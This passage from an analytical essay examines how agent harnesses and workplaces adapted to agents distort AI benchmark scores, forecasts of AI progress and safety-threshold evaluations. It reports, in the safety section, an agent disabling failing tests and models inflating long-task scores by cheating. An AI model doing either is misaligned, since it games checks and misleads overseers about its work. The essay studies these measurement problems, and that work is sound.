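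The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. The new environment alone reduces the old model's failure rate from 60% to 45%, a drop of one quarter, and the new model alone reduces it from 60% to 40%, a drop of one third. If the two reductions multiplied, the failure rate with both changes would be 60% × 3/4 × 2/3 = 30%. The actual rate is 32%, so most of the 7-point overlap disappears. It is therefore correct to say both that the changes interfere with each other when measured by passes and that they work almost independently when measured by failures.

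### Interactions in real scores

The interaction is much larger in GPT-6 Astra's scores. ARC Prize ran the model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before acting. Going from low to maximum effort raised the score by 45 points in the Standard harness, from 17.5% to 62.7%, but by less than one point with the Provider Adapter, from 98.0% to 98.6%. The difference is partly a ceiling effect, since the adapter score was already close to 100% at low effort. At that effort level, the score was 80 points higher with the adapter than in the Standard harness.

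Interactions can also be positive, so that neither change has much effect without the other. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a test in which agents download trade records from an unreliable service and clean them up. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no model scored 96.8. The harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result, which left the model almost nothing to decide. The grading program also checked the format of the answer and not the records, so it gave invented data the same mark as correct data.

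Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran seven models with the old and new versions of the harness and the grader. With the old harness, the models tied under either grader. The new harness let the models make the decisions themselves, but the old grader still misjudged their work. Either repair would therefore have seemed useless if tried alone. With both repairs, the scores reflected which models had done the task, and eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 on the repaired test.

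One of the four scores is missing, so only part of the calculation is possible. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is 92 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and the two models were released two months apart, but the harness changed as well. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, 55 points more than Sol. Changing the harness then added another 37 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right about those last 37 points, but its headline understates the model's contribution, which is the larger of the two when the model is changed before the harness.

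Making the comparison in the other order requires Sol's score with the adapter on the same games, which ARC Prize's results don't include. OpenAI's own test suggests Sol would have improved too, since it gained 25 points on the public games.

### What the design needs and where it fails

All four conditions must use the same tasks, grading, time limits and model settings, or the score differences will reflect more than the two changes. The tasks should also be ones nobody used while improving the environment, since the new environment may otherwise contain the answers.

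Old environments are fairly easy to recover from a repository's history, as Lulla and colleagues did, but old models are harder to keep because a vendor can withdraw them. Once that happens, no one can fill in the missing score. A company that plans to rebuild its repository should run the old model on the finished version while it still can, or include a model whose weights it can download and store.

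OpenAI's team unintentionally carried out half of the design when it switched to GPT-5.2 without changing its repository. The repository was already the new environment, so the increase in merged pull requests corresponds to the 13 points in the example, not the 20.

Random variation between runs affects the interaction most, because it combines the errors of all four scores. If the scores in the example each came from 100 separate attempts, the margin of error on the averaged model effect of 16.5 points would be about 9.5 points either way. The margin on the interaction of −7 would be about 19 points. Reducing that margin to 7 points would take roughly 740 attempts in each of the four conditions, which would cost about $2,500 at the 84 cents per run that Kozyrev and colleagues paid. Running the same tasks in every condition reduces the number of attempts needed, because a hard task tends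 to be hard in all four.

A more basic difficulty is that developers fit models and harnesses to each other. Guo and colleagues describe how planning, checking and tool use, which the harness used to handle, are increasingly part of a model's training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol to work with its earlier reasoning in view, so the simple harness for ARC-AGI-3 tested it in conditions it had not been trained for. Zhang and colleagues cite a harness that LangChain, an agent software company, had tuned for one model and in which another model scored lower. METR saw early signs that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and it compared each vendor's product with the harness that suited the model better.

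In such cases, a low score for the old model in the new surroundings may only mean that the two don't match. The calculation still works, but its result applies only to that pairing. A repository can also be fitted to one model, as OpenAI's was when the team sped up its builds for GPT-5.3. When neither part is usable without the other, it makes more sense to treat the pair as one product than to split the credit.

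Vendors also tend to give companies a new harness at about the same time as a new model. Separating the effects of model, harness and environment takes eight conditions instead of the four needed for two factors, and none of the published comparisons described here varies more than two.

### What to publish with a score

The most detailed proposal is the Harness Card by Zhang and colleagues. It would accompany every agent score and list the time and step limits, the tools, how the harness manages the context window, the retry and stopping rules, the records kept, the checks on the agent's work, and its permissions. They don't want a single standard harness, because it would suit some models better and hide real progress in harness design. They ask anyone comparing models to either hold one named harness fixed or vary it on purpose, testing at least two models in two harnesses and reporting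 how often the ranking reversed.

Vats and Golev want leaderboards to rank harness-model pairs and to show tokens, idle turns and failure types next to the pass rate. Hardy and colleagues ask evaluators to say first whether they are ranking models or systems, and to test models in several harnesses before claiming anything about the models themselves. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues add an easily checked condition, that a score supports a claim about a model only if the model, not the harness, makes the decisions that the claim is about. Otherwise, the evaluator should either let the model make those decisions or call the result a score for the whole system.

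Some people reply that the separation is artificial because nobody uses a model without a harness. Customers who buy Claude Code or Codex want to know how well that product works. OpenAI similarly recommends tests that use the same settings as its products. Hardy and colleagues' figures partly support this reply, since rankings of complete systems were very reliable and rankings of models often weren't.

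Zhang and colleagues accept the reply for buyers, but not for people who read a leaderboard as a ranking of models. ARC Prize reached much the same position by publishing both scores. Its Standard harness compares models on equal terms, while its Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. The Standard score can be more useful to a company that builds its own harness, and the Provider Adapter score to one that buys the finished product, as long as the product has the same settings as the test.

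Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not stop a developer from trying many harnesses and publishing the most flattering result. Their Harness Card also has no entry for the documents and code that the agent works on. This omission does no harm in a benchmark that gives every agent the same files, but those files are the main thing companies change when they adapt their workplaces to agents. The two experts' selections from the pharmaceutical company's records led to different pass rates, but a complete Harness Card would have been identical for both.

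## Effects on forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters often estimate when AI will reach some level of capability by fitting a line to past measurements and extending it. If part of the past rise came from companies adapting their workplaces to agents, the line may be steeper than the models' own progress, and later measurements may rise more slowly once companies finish adapting. The size of this effect depends on the measure used. Time horizons leave out most changes to workplaces, estimates of uplift include them, and benchmark indices reflect them only indirectly.

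### Time horizons and missing context

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate a time horizon, the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled contractors to do most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. It then runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and h is the agent's horizon, the curve has the form

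**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)**

where b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the chance is one half. GPT-5's horizon came out at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

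METR makes its tasks self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, so that they are fair to people and agents. The contractors get the same instructions as the agents and know little or nothing about the project beforehand. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and thinks professionals doing similar work in their own jobs would probably be quicker. It points out that most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with the code.

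A company that records its rules where an agent can find them makes its work more like METR's tests. Suppose an agent has a two-hour time horizon but fails at a repair that would take a programmer 30 minutes, because the rule it needs is in an old Slack conversation. After someone adds the rule to the repository, the agent can do the repair. The company gets more useful work out of the agent, but the measured horizon stays at two hours, because METR's tasks already included the information the agent needed. Forecasters who look only at time horizons will miss this gain, while those who assume that agents already do as well in every company as in METR's tests will expect too much of them in workplaces that nobody has prepared.

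The harness can affect a model's measured time horizon, since METR picks a harness for each model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks. But a single harness improvement wouldn't shift the trend much. The horizon has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. At that rate, a harness that lengthened a model's horizon by a quarter would put the model 4 × log₂(1.25), or about 1.3, months ahead of the trend.

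Real work also differs from the test in ways that missing context doesn't explain. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, they did substantially worse when METR judged the results as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Documentation can close part of this gap. He and colleagues, for example, used it to get agents to follow more of a project's unstated rules. But a file of conventions seems less likely to help an agent decide which feature is worth building.

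METR updated its measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It had considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the older tasks. Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

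Much of the preparation that companies describe in their case reports consists of making results checkable, as Spotify did with its build checks and Carlini did by testing against GCC. Models improve fastest on tasks with automatic checks, because developers can train models on them, so this preparation moves more of a company's work into that category. It won't help much with decisions whose success is slow to confirm, such as which research direction to pursue.

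### Twenty-one months to an Automated Coder

Estimates of uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, come closer to measuring what a company gets from its agents, so they include the effects of its workplace. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post from early 2026, estimates that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.4x at the start of the year and 1.6x soon afterwards. It attributes the rise to better models, better tools, changed workflows and people switching to work that benefits more from AI, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

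In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made uplift its preferred input for forecasting when an "Automated Coder" will arrive (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). With an Automated Coder, the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group had previously relied on time horizons, but it was unclear how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

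In the simplest version of the new model, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Subtracting 1 leaves only what AI adds, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present coding uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. The time needed is

**5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months**

which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

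Suppose, as an invented example, that the model accounts for only 1.6x of today's 2x and a workplace adapted to agents accounts for the rest. If the model has to reach 20x by itself, its gain above 1x starts at 0.6 instead of 1, so the calculation becomes 5 × log₂(19/0.6), or about 25 months. The next table compares this with two other invented cases.

| Assumption | Calculation | Months |
|---|---|---|
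| Kokotajlo's medians | 5 × log₂(19/1) | 21 |
| Model provides 1.6x now and must reach 20x alone | 5 × log₂(19/0.6) | 25 |
| Model provides 1.6x now, and the workplace keeps multiplying its effect by 1.25 | 5 × log₂(15/0.6) | 23 |
| Model provides all of the 2x, but doubling takes 6 months | 6 × log₂(19/1) | 25 |

The third row is probably more realistic than the second, because a company doesn't lose its documentation when a new model arrives. The model then has to reach only 16x, and the delay shrinks to about two months. The last row shows that a one-month error in the doubling time matters as much as the correction in the second row. Adaptation could also cause an error in the doubling time. If companies improved their models and their workplaces during the same months, a forecaster who credited all the growth to the models would overestimate how fast the models were improving.

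All of these differences are much smaller than the disagreement among the three forecasters. Their overall median dates for an Automated Coder, which reflected factors that this simple model omits, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

The inputs were also uncertain. Kokotajlo considered estimates of present uplift ranging from 1.04x in a METR trial to 4x in an Anthropic staff survey. The results of Anthropic's surveys had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Correcting for one unusually strong model raised the estimate to about 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

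### Trials and surveys

The 1.04x comes from a trial that participants' own choices made less reliable. METR's early-2025 trial had found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) said that newer data suggested a material speed-up, but that this kind of randomised trial had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed those tasks up and didn't want to risk doing them by hand. Many also ran agents on several tasks at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took.

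If AI makes half of a developer's work twice as fast and the other half 1.1 times as fast, the developer works about 1.4 times as fast overall. If the developer leaves the first half out of the study, the researchers measure 1.1x. METR's range of 1.04x to 1.2x is biased downward in this way, which is why Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as something like a lower bound. Developers who have rebuilt their repositories for agents presumably have the most to lose from a week without agents, so the trial may be least informative about the workplaces that have adapted most.

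Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. When asked the same question about different dates, they estimated that the value multiplier was 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were this large.

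By the AI Futures Project's formula, the respondents' figures for the past year imply a doubling time of about 7 months, and their forecast implies one of about 20 months. With a 5-month doubling time, 2x in March 2026 would become 6.3x a year later. The comparison is loose because value isn't the same as coding speed, but it suggests that the respondents expected AI's contribution to grow much more slowly than in the August model.

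METR was more critical of a survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. In a May review, METR (2026) objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them, and noted its own earlier findings that people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

Counting code avoids relying on self-reports. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output (Kwa, 2026), though others at METR disagree. The inference assumes that code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Adapting a workplace to agents could make this assumption false. For example, OpenAI's agents rewrote library code instead of importing it, which added lines without adding anything for the user.

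### Anthropic's benchmark index

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, tried to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. It followed eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and about fifteen interviews with the company's staff. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

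The main public evidence is AECI, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. It is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. The figures appear in two outside summaries, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

| Estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier one |
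|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, with 1.3x or 3x unsurprising |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing it | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4x |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Assumptions about how benchmark tasks vary in difficulty affect the result more, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well. The 1.4x could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

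METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. The 80% covers AI's whole contribution, without separating the effect of better models from the effect of workplaces adapted to them. Benchmarks come with their own files, so tidying Anthropic's code wouldn't directly raise a model's score, but it could help agents build the next model sooner. That gain would presumably count toward the 80%, even if an older model could have produced some of it in the same tidy repository.

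Outsiders can't check this from the public version because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had to withhold estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and important intermediate measures. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

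The people interviewed attributed the speed-up to several causes. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and that AI had let them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

### A jump or a steeper line

A one-off improvement can look like a faster trend if the record is short. Suppose an index usually rises by 12 points a year, and one year a better test harness adds another 6. The index rises by 18 points that year and by 12 the next. A forecaster who expected it to keep rising by 18 points a year would overestimate it by 6 points after one more year and by 12 after two.

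Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with only Anthropic's released models, one could similarly argue for a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and an unchanged pace otherwise. Including the unreleased models makes that much harder to believe, because they continue along the steeper line, and raises the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. This is evidence against a one-off gain from any source, including a reorganised workplace, although a company that kept adapting could produce a lasting rise.

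The training method behind reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering, could also explain the faster progress without agents or adapted workplaces. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. In a 2026 comment on the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), posted after METR's report came out, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that each company sped up once and asks why Anthropic's change shouldn't simply be the same training method arriving later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published that April, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

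METR's own account is partly consistent with this. METR thinks other causes probably accounted for much of the speed-up when it began in late 2025, and that AI's share grew later. The redacted evidence may be enough to settle how much AI contributed, but the public cannot check it and has to rely on METR's account.

There is also a quantitative reason to doubt that adaptation alone explains a doubling. Cotra works out how much more productive researchers would have to be. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, which haven't sped up, so better algorithms must be arriving roughly two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

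**√(labour × experiment compute)**

and with the same compute, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Allowing for the fact that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, Cotra guesses about 10 times. This is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported on average in informal polls on Slack, though METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

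In the same model, a rebuilt workplace that made researchers 25% more productive would speed up discovery by only about 12%, since √1.25 ≈ 1.12. The gain would also fade as the easy ideas ran out, unless the workplace kept improving. Adaptation may still have been necessary for stronger AI models to have their full effect. In that case, the two would interact as in the earlier two-by-two example, and neither should be credited with the whole gain.

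Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious than Cotra about what comes next. Progress doubled without a matching increase in compute, which rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold it back. But the shortage could still slow progress later, and Davidson is unsure whether progress will keep accelerating once AI does all the research.

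### The forecast of 10 November

The AI Futures Project replaced its August forecast within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's figures to mean that AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (about 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

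The new forecast mainly concerns a "Superhuman AI Researcher". This is roughly the point when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

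Their methods gave different dates. The latest, mid-2028, came from extending the trend in self-reported labour uplift, the method closest to the simple August model. Extending Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027. The group's full model gave February 2027 when restricted to simulated histories in which AI's effect on the pace reached 1.7x in November 2026. Also requiring the effect to be only 1.2x in May made the prediction later, because growth in those histories was slower than in most of the others.

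As another illustration with an invented share, if one-off adaptation made up a quarter of what METR credits to AI, the models' own effect on the pace would be 2^0.6, or about 1.5x instead of 1.7x. Correcting for adaptation can also make a forecast earlier. One of the group's methods tracks how much AI's contribution to software research grows with each point on the benchmark index. It predicts December 2027 if the staff's reports of their past uplift are accurate, and July 2027 if AI contributed almost nothing a year ago, because the contribution must then have grown faster to reach its present level. If adaptation explains some of today's uplift, models are further from the goal than they seem. They are also improving faster than they seem if adaptation explains more of last year's uplift than of today's.

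Forecasters may not need to correct for adaptation at all. The AI Futures Project wants to know when research at a leading company will run without people, and that company's tools and documentation will help make this possible. Anthropic can use a well-organised repository to build its next model whether or not anyone else has one. The correction matters more to someone who uses Anthropic's uplift to predict what a bank or a hospital will gain from the same model. The estimate also matters for safety rules, because METR's companion review of Anthropic's August risk report (METR, 2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

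### Motors in old factories

Slow adaptation can also hide progress. The usual precedent is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine through a system of shafts and belts. The first owners to electrify often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. In 1899, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing, and they took about two more decades to reach half.

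The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had given machines their own motors. They could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines to suit the work instead of the shafts. Anyone judging the electric motor by factory output in 1900 would have thought it unimportant, while extending the growth of the 1920s would have led to forecasts that were too high, because removing the shafts was a one-time change.

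METR's developer trials may show the same delay on a small scale. Early-2025 tools slowed experienced developers down, and later ones appeared to speed them up. Models improved a great deal in between, but developers also had time to learn the tools and adapt their projects to them. The trials don't separate these causes, so the apparent change from a slowdown to a speed-up could overstate how much the models improved.

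Adapting to agents should take less time than adapting to electric motors did. Factory owners had good reason to wait until their old buildings wore out, but agents can do much of the work of rebuilding a repository, as Codex did at OpenAI. Older companies may take much longer, since even Spotify, after years of standardising, had code that its agent Honk couldn't migrate.

Forecasters predicting AI's effects on jobs, output or the pace of research should account for both better models and better-prepared workplaces, but forecast the two separately because they may improve at different rates. A company could collect the data by keeping last year's model and occasionally giving it this year's work in this year's repository. The old model's improvement over its earlier results on similar work would roughly measure how much the workplace had contributed.

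## Effects on safety evaluations and capability thresholds

A company buying an agent wants to know how well it will do that company's work in that company's files. A safety evaluator, who may work for the developer, a government or an outside group such as METR, wants to know the most that the model could do in any setting it may meet before the next test. Those settings could include a criminal's harness, a customer's well-documented repository and the developer's own research department. In the notation used earlier for pass rates, the evaluator is looking for

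**max f(m, h, e, x)**

over every harness h and environment e that someone could plausibly give the model m in that time, where x is a dangerous task.

Evaluators can try only a few combinations, so they learn more from a success than from a failure. If the model completes the task without luck or cheating, the maximum is at least that high. If it fails, the setting may be the cause. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation is really a claim about "a testing configuration".

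Testing a model in a minimal harness can make it look safer than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled once the harness kept its reasoning, so an evaluator who saw only the lower score would have underestimated the model's capabilities. Results from a carefully prepared setting can also overstate how well agents would perform elsewhere. Agents given the experts' nine or so files did better than they would have with the pharmaceutical company's full drive.

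Overestimating a dangerous capability is usually less harmful than underestimating it, though it can lead a developer to withhold a useful model. In evaluations of behaviour, however, a workplace well adapted to agents can hide dangerous behaviour. Spotify's agent disabled failing tests until the company added checks that stopped it. Someone who had watched the agent only in a repository with strict checks might have concluded that the model rarely takes such shortcuts.

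### Elicitation step by step

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and harness design. Under guidelines METR published in 2024, the evaluator starts by dividing the tasks into a development set for experimenting and a test set that is set aside until the end. Both sets should contain tasks of similar kinds and difficulty.

The evaluator then runs the model in several harnesses on the development set, with the tools and token budget that a determined user would have, and keeps the best harness. Next, the evaluator reads the failed runs closely to separate real failures from spurious ones. A failure is spurious if the model could have done the task but something easily fixed got in the way, such as a badly formatted tool call, a missing software package or a refusal. For example, GPT-5 tended to end METR's tasks early with an offer to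 do more. The evaluator fixes the cause for all tasks at once, perhaps by changing the prompt, because hints for a particular task would raise the score without showing anything about the model.

Finally, the evaluator freezes the set-up and runs the test set. The development score is unreliable because the evaluator chose the harness with the highest one. Suppose ten harnesses each have a true pass rate of 50%, and the evaluator tries each on 50 tasks. If luck affects each harness separately, the best of the ten will score about 61% on average. On the test set, it should score about 50%.

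A model can also appear to succeed at a task by cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted attempts involving cheating as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR trusts its test.

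The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists proper elicitation and consistent protocols across models among the things that make an assessment valid. These two can conflict, as they did in the dispute over ARC-AGI-3's harness.

### Four days with o1-preview

METR's work on OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 is an early example of how much elicitation can matter. In METR's first harness, the new reasoning model performed much worse than GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. METR spent four days changing the harness, and with the same weights, o1-preview then performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. An evaluator who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported that o1-preview was less capable than its predecessor. Even after the changes, METR said it couldn't put a confident upper limit on the model's abilities.

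The US and UK AI safety institutes tested the full o1 model in December 2024 and called their results "a partial assessment of model capabilities at a particular point in time" (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

Anthropic had similar trouble. In an October 2024 review of its safety policy's first year, it acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or sampling several answers and choosing the best. It believed it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models' capabilities.

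More elicitation doesn't always help, but an evaluator has to try it to find out. In February 2026, METR found no measurable benefit from replacing its own harnesses with the vendors' products.

### Gains measured in training compute

In 2023, Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas tried to put such improvements on a common scale, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. If S(C) is the score of a plain model trained with compute C, and a tool raises that score to T, then

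**gain = C′ / C, where S(C′) = T**

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test without a search tool and 55% with one. If a model trained with ten times the compute also scores 55% without the tool, the tool's gain is equivalent to a 10x increase in training compute.

Davidson and colleagues surveyed published results for prompting, tools, harnesses, choosing among several answers, and training on better data. Most of these techniques improved performance by as much as a more than 5x increase in training compute would, and some by as much as a more than 20x increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A cheap change made after a safety test could therefore improve a model as much as a much larger training run.

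A compute-equivalent gain applies only to the benchmark used to measure it. For GPT-5-nano, CODESTRUCT's gain would be large on SWE-bench Verified and small on CodeAssistBench. Calculating the gain also requires comparable models trained with different amounts of compute. The 2026 harness comparisons mostly report percentage points, tokens or time horizons instead.

*Frontier Lag* cites a 2024 METR result in which changing the elicitation affected scores on certain agentic tasks much more than changing the model version did. More recent comparisons found effects ranging from none to very large, so no single multiplier can convert a score measured without extra elicitation into a maximum score.

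Anthropic applies a similar idea to new models. According to its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company estimates how much more compute the previous model would have needed to match the new one. It describes this work as early-stage.

### Sixteen members of staff

The February report also shows how hard it is to test a threshold based on real work. One section argues that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research and concludes that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic uses AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as robotics and weapons development.

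Anthropic's tests could no longer determine whether Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model scored near the maximum on one internal set of research tasks. On another set, based partly on scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own projects, it scored 0.613. The designer had set 0.6 as the threshold below which Anthropic could rule out that equivalence.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its harness and tools. Anthropic reported that none of them thought this was more than 50% likely.

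The question sensibly covers changes that might come after the test, but the answers show how much depends on the environment. Staff said the model couldn't manage itself through a vague, week-long task, and better documents probably wouldn't fix that. They also said it lacked the organisational context to set priorities and had too little awareness of context across large codebases. A company can supply some of that context by writing it down, as OpenAI's team did in its docs folder. Doing so might have closed part of the gap between Opus 4.6 and an entry-level researcher without a new model.

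In its May *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. One reason was that the lowest answer available in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 30%, they would all have chosen that answer, even though a 30% chance isn't very low.

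Anthropic followed up with the five people who had initially chosen a higher answer and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of them never answered the actual question. METR had no reason to think there had been strong pressure, though it saw only summaries, and it warned that people may feel more pressure in conversation to give a reassuring answer. The survey's title also mentioned the safety level at stake, and the key table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

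METR was especially sceptical that staff could judge how much elicitation would improve a model they had hardly used. The o1-preview case supports that doubt, since few people would have predicted what four days of work achieved. The survey question covered only "modest" improvements, but the risk report omitted that word and so slightly overstated what the staff had ruled out. The three-month horizon could also end before the next risk report, which may come up to six months later.

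METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field. Public use exposes a model to far more environments than an evaluator can, but the evidence arrives after release. For future surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance". It also suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, but it was published without redactions.

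### Twice the rate of progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated research. The models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and double the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much.
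- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than factors such as more staff, more compute or general productivity.
- Continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Under the policy, doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined improvement of 9x. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an improvement of 81x.

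The median respondent to the February survey reported a 100% gain in productivity. By the square-root rule that Cotra used, doubling labour with the same compute for experiments speeds up algorithmic progress by √2, or about 1.4 times. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate and accounts for half of progress, as in the policy's example, the overall rate is

**(1 + √2) / 2 ≈ 1.2 times normal**

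To double the overall rate, algorithmic progress would have to triple, and that would take nine times the labour.

The July version also clarifies that the threshold isn't met if progress is steady or slowing, even when AI makes it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. For example, AI might keep progress at its old rate when it would otherwise have fallen by half. Anthropic says the threshold should catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, but admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

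In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to a story on Webull. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company describing a doubling as a potential early warning. The danger Anthropic has in mind is effective compute growing by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion in one year. Anthropic later judged that Claude Fable 5.1's ability to speed up its research was "in line with current trends". METR's November estimate of roughly doubled progress puts the company close to the early-warning level.

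### A threshold inside one workplace

Anthropic applies this threshold in a workplace where Claude writes more than 80% of the merged code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model multiplies researchers' labour by 7.2 in an ordinary workplace, and that adapting the workplace to agents raises this by 25%, to 9. The calculation above then gives an overall rate of 1.84 times normal in the ordinary workplace and 2 times in the adapted one, so the same model would reach the threshold only in the adapted workplace.

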